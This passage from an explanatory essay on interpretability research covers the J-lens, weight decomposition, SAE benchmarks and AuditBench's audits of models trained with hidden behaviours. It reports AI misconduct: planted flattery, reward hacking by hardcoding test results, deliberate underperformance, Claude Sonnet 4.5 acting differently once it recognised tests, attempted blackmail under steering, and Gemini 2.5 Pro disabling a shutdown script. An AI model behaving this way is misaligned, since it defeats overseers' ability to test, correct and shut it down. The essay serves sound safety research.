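J = average of (change in the final vector at position t′ / change in the layer's vector h at position t)

over 1,000 prompts, covering every position t and every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last step, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of words. Each word has its own direction in the layer, and *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) shows that projecting h onto that direction gives the word's score, apart from a final rescaling that doesn't affect the ranking.

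The averaging separates what an activation generally makes a model likely to say from its effect in one particular prompt. One could instead fit a linear map that predicts the output from the activation, but such a map also picks up whatever usually accompanies a concept. Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens trained this way tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that the J-lens and the best linear prediction can differ in a language model because features that are usually zero don't follow a bell curve. For example, take the function x³. If x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the function's average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If x is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.

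The J-lens largely avoids treating patterns in the data as features of the model. In the earlier example, the Jacobian of x + y is (1, 1) whether or not the data lies on a parabola. The J-lens can also read both "elephant" and "large" from the same activation, because its readings don't have to sum to any particular total.

There is good evidence that J-lens directions matter when a model puts something into words. Gurnee and colleagues split the activation vectors for various concepts into a part made from 16 J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. They then told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and swapped its choice for another. Swapping the J-lens part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Variance was a poor guide to importance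 here, though a test answered with a word favours directions chosen for their effect on words.

Other tasks hardly depend on these directions. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whatever the task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer in nearly every trial when the model had to name the language or reason about it, but had little effect when the model only had to continue the passage or spot an anomaly in it. So even the J-lens can show a concept that the model isn't using for the task. The J-lens averages over many contexts, so it shows what an activation could be used for, and an intervention is still needed to test whether the model uses it in a particular context.

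The J-lens can also miss information that the model is using. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping lengths in the forties for lengths in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, it answered "46". This time numbers did appear in the J-lens, and the same swap changed the answer to "65".

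The J-lens generally accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in activations. Its readings were mostly noise in the first third of the model and sometimes made no sense in later layers. It is also limited to concepts that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Researchers are working on extensions for longer phrases, but even with those, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model connects the three.

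*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the J-lens as a way to find a model's variables, which usually reveals little about how the model computes them. The reviewer's team reproduced several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of mistakes or because the model was weaker. On questions with an intermediate step, such as finding the capital of the country that makes champagne, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the country.

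That result could have a purely geometric explanation. If "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities, changing "France" also changes "Paris", even if the model never takes the intermediate step. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the country worked better than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this explanation there. The reviewer thinks the questions for Qwen may have been so easy that the results can't show whether it took the intermediate step.

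### Starting from the weights

The J-lens takes its list of possible concepts from the vocabulary. Decomposing the weights doesn't need such a list. Each of the pieces into which Bushnaq and colleagues split a weight matrix W reads from a vector v and writes to a vector u, so the output of the matrix is

Wx = (v₁ · x)u₁ + (v₂ · x)u₂ + …

On any given input, the model should behave almost normally with only the few pieces that matter.

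In principle, this solves the problem in most of the earlier examples. One piece of the weight matrix could read the elephant direction and another the furriness direction, because the pieces have to add up to the matrix, not to the activation. The parabola has no effect on the weights of a network that never uses it. In the approximation of x², the next layer's weights contain the direction (1, 2, 2), so a researcher can find it without guessing.

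However, the weights alone don't determine the pieces. For example, a matrix that leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged could be split into one piece for each axis, or one piece for each axis after any rotation, and the outputs would be exactly the same. Training selects between these versions by favoring those in which few pieces matter at once. This replaces the assumption that few features are active with the assumption that a model uses few of its mechanisms on each input. The new assumption is closer to the question researchers care about, but it could also be wrong.

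The method also depends on data. Bushnaq and colleagues use a second transformer, which receives the original model's activations from all layers, to decide which pieces matter on an input. A mechanism that is rarely needed in the training text could be hard to find. Researchers still need examples to work out what each piece means. Even if we know every weight in a classifier that separates A from B, we can't tell whether it is safe without knowing what A and B are.

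The results so far come from a language model with 67 million parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe the simplified account as mostly faithful to how the model works. To test this, they used an optimiser to search for changes that would make the decomposed model's predictions differ as much as possible from the original's. The KL divergence was 0.83 after about 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, by which point the predictions had almost nothing in common. Pieces that seem not to matter can still change the predictions greatly in certain combinations, although those combinations may never occur in normal use.

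Most mechanisms also involve more than one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues group related pieces with a clustering algorithm, but the algorithm can't detect circuits that span several positions in the text. An induction head is one such circuit, because it depends on information that an earlier head stored at another position.

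## Do these methods find problems that simpler checks miss?

Tools for examining a model's internals have sometimes found problems that simpler checks missed, but improved prompting has often worked at least as well. Most of the evidence is about newer tools, especially sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because few of these comparisons have included the older methods.

Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers can't directly check whether a method has found the right ones. They can instead test whether the method works better on a practical task, such as finding a hidden flaw, than prompting the model, reading its answers or searching its training data.

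### Testing a method without an answer key

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tested SAEs on a task researchers already understood well. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible and found that three facts about the sentence matter: which name appears once, which appears twice, and which comes first.

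Makelov and colleagues computed a vector for each possible value of each fact. For example,

vector for "the answer is Mary" = average activation when the answer is Mary − average activation over all sentences

Replacing the vector for one name with the vector for another should change the model's answer to match. The paper compared such edits with edits made using SAE features. Some SAEs trained on sentences from this task did about as well as the hand-built vectors.

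This result is encouraging for SAEs, and the comparison is fair because it doesn't require them to find the same directions. But researchers have to work out the relevant facts again for every new task, which auditors looking for an unknown problem can't do.

### Searching for planted flaws

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four teams discovered the objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools help teams succeed, and a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again.

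AI agents can repeat an audit as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes one that uncovered the hidden goal in the same challenge, using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one example, the agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. However, because the agent had several tools, it might have succeeded without any particular one.

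Sheshadri and colleagues therefore varied the tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them further, in a weaker or a stronger form, to stop them from confessing.

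An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The agent could always chat with the model. Its success rates with some of the additional tools were:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
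| Automated user messages | 53.2% |
| Automated answer openings | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. In each, a second language model writes many varied prompts and the agent reads all the replies. The prompts make the audited model continue a piece of raw text, write the user's next message or begin its answer with particular words. When the agent wrote these prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

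Five tools used the model's internals: two kinds of steering vector, an SAE, a model trained to describe activations in words, and the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to activations from an earlier layer. They helped on the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing, where the average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made little difference when the models had learned from conversations instead. On models with stronger training against confessing, their average success rate was almost four percentage points lower than for chat alone. The SAE and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

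The SAE helped in one case. Some models criticised attempts to regulate AI when they discussed specific legislation. On one of the easier models, the agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE, which showed it features related to AI governance. But automated text completion and automated answer openings each led to the right answer in 15 runs.

None of the internal tools helped with models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When the agent had two of these models write user messages, the models made up users who worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to test how the models treated such users, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

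AuditBench's agent had no tools for examining neurons, principal components, attention patterns or the influence of training examples, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about those methods. The agent also couldn't compare a model with its original version. This omission is important because, in Minder and colleagues' tests of narrowly finetuned models, agents had done much better with activation differences than with chat alone.

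*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) introduces two comparisons of this kind and tests them on AuditBench. The first splits the change in each weight matrix into simple pieces and keeps only the largest. The second exaggerates the differences between two models' token scores to bring out words that the finetuned model would rarely produce. The first method can isolate a planted behaviour, which suggests that finetuning concentrates its effect in very few pieces. This might be less true of other models, because Sheshadri and colleagues taught the behaviours through small add-on matrices, which limit the change in each weight matrix to at most 64 pieces.

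### Why a relevant clue may not help

A tool can reveal useful information and still have a low success rate. Some of the AuditBench models cheated at impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into their code. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but agents still asked general questions about coding and puzzles. The relevance of those features is easy to see for someone who already knows about the cheating, so testing whether a tool's output looks relevant will overstate how much it helps an auditor.

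Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent investigated these false confessions. The transcripts from Petri helped the agent notice that a model deferred to users even when they were wrong. It found this behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them. But the transcripts made it worse at identifying an exaggerated concern for animal welfare, which it found in 37 runs instead of 60.

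Some of these failures are due more to the agent than to the tools. The agent never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent might make better use of an SAE. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between what tools reveal and what agents do with it may narrow as agents improve.

Prompting also has limits. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues ran an auditing game in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests. Auditors who could see only inputs and outputs couldn't reliably identify these models, and neither could simple methods that used the models' internals. Further training restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it also improved some honest models, which could make them look as if they had underperformed on purpose.

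### A problem that ordinary tests missed

The best example of an internal method catching something that ordinary tests missed is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025). On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and deliberately chose the most ethical action when it did. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

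The method was very simple. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

Steering can also cause bad behaviour that the model would not otherwise show, so the 8% may not be the rate in real use. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without leading it to attempt blackmail, one of the behaviours researchers were looking for. The result is good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but weaker evidence of the true rate.

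### Making a model write about a concept

Auditing tests whether a method can find a problem. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on two other tasks: detecting a concept in text and steering a model to write about it. It used two Gemma 2 models and, for each of four layers, 500 concepts taken from descriptions of SAE features. Methods that learn from labels received 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. The detection test also included misleading examples that used a related word in a different sense.

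For steering, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score was

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any of the three ratings is zero, the score is zero, so an answer that keeps mentioning baseball but ignores the question gets a zero.

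Prompting steered the models best, followed by finetuning. The only internal method that competed with them was Wu and colleagues' new one, which learns a single direction for both detection and steering. For detection, one of the best methods was the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. SAEs did worse than this difference at both tasks, even though the concepts came from descriptions of the SAEs' own features.

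The researchers also tested PCA and linear probes, and neither was competitive with prompting or finetuning at steering. PCA was unlikely to work because the researchers used only examples that contained the concept. PCA subtracts the average, which removes whatever the examples have in common, including the concept, as it did with the shared questions in Lu and colleagues' study of roles. The first principal component then shows how the examples differ from one another, perhaps in whether they are code or prose.

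Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They labelled SAE features using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic. A feature could get the label "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in most baseball posts but in few other posts. They kept only the features that also seemed likely to affect the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. These features steered the model almost as well as finetuning had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

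The comparison with finetuning favours SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches between features and labels. They therefore tested concepts for which the SAE had a good feature, while AxBench tested a broader sample. Their method also needs labelled text, and avoiding that need was one of the main attractions of SAEs. But the improvement suggests that bad labels and settings caused part of SAEs' poor result in AxBench.

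### Why two research groups changed direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It mainly measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of active features. Nanda and colleagues now think relying on this measure was a mistake, because nobody knew what a smaller error meant for anything researchers wanted to do.

The team learned more from practical tasks. Probes using a few SAE features mostly didn't work better on unfamiliar text, contrary to the team's prediction, and SAEs also did poorly at making models forget knowledge. SAEs were more useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. For example, they revealed that a model represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing. The team reduced its work on SAEs because it thought they weren't useful enough to justify the effort the field was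 putting into them.

By December 2025, the team had also stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering (working out the whole procedure a network uses) and turned to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. In this approach, researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

Nanda and colleagues give two main reasons for the change. Models now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested, and reverse-engineering has made less progress than the team hoped. SAEs still leave large errors, and when researchers remove one part of a network, other parts often compensate. Models also increasingly reason in long chains and use outside tools, so there is much more to explain.

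The team investigated one problem by reading the model's reasoning and changing its prompt, without needing to examine its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

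Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards present-day safety work for partly different reasons. Lindsey explains that the team increasingly worries that models' answers and written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also moved because Anthropic needs to investigate recent misbehaviour, which often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

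For the same reasons, the results of today's comparisons may not last. Reading Gemini's reasoning worked because it mentioned the conflict. If models write down less of their thinking, simple checks will get worse, and internal methods could outperform them even if the internal methods don't improve.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

Nanda and colleagues think an additional researcher would probably achieve more with the pragmatic approach than by reverse-engineering networks, but they don't think everyone should stop reverse-engineering. It was still the larger field in 2025. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked on it full-time, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* put the figure for pragmatic interpretability at 30 to 60.

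One argument for continuing is that people can rarely predict which scientific ideas will be useful. One reader pointed out in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen how their theories would change the world, let alone planned for results within ten years. Someone objected in reply that most progress comes from small improvements. The examples are also selective, because they leave out the curiosity-driven research that led nowhere. But the field is only a few years old, which is a short time to judge an attempt to explain such complicated systems.

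Safety is a stronger reason to seek a full explanation of a network. Such an explanation could reveal a flaw that nobody thought to test for, while practical tests use flaws that somebody has planted or already noticed.

The human time required is a serious obstacle. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. At four hours for every 50 words, a 5,000-word chain of reasoning would take 400 hours, even if the difficulty didn't grow with length. AI agents can now do some of this work, as they did when they described neurons for Tigges and colleagues, but researchers would still have to check and interpret the results.

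### What a lost benchmark shows

A method that loses a benchmark may still give insight into a model. AxBench measures control, and prompting gives good control without explaining the model. If we ask a model to write about baseball and it does, we learn nothing about how it represents baseball. Prompting is also especially hard to beat at control because developers train these models to follow instructions.

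*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that if researchers judge interpretability by such comparisons, the work that beats the baseline will survive, whether or not it produces any understanding. This is a reasonable objection to measuring insight by steering scores, but it isn't a good reason to avoid practical tests altogether, because understanding should lead to predictions that can turn out to be wrong. Nanda and colleagues give the example that if a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

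As with sparse probes, these tests are more convincing on new cases, because a direction that also works on different kinds of prompts is much less likely to be a coincidence.

Shared benchmarks also make the field less dependent on fashion. SAEs became the dominant method before researchers had systematically compared them with simple alternatives, and many researchers lost interest in them just as quickly. Regular comparisons could have tempered both reactions and helped less popular methods get attention.

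If a method does worse than a simpler one at a single task, that is evidence about its usefulness for that task. SAEs can be bad at steering and still be good at suggesting what to investigate, as they were for the models that opposed AI regulation. But the more kinds of tasks a method fails at, the harder it is to believe that it provides an insight that none of them would reveal.

Most of the older methods haven't been through enough of these tests for that argument to apply. Shone and Dunlap's neuron detectors usually did worse than trained classifiers, but nobody has given neuron descriptions or influence scores to the AuditBench agent. The agent does much better with automated prompting than with chat alone, so a useful test would be to add these tools to automated prompting and see whether the agent finds anything more.
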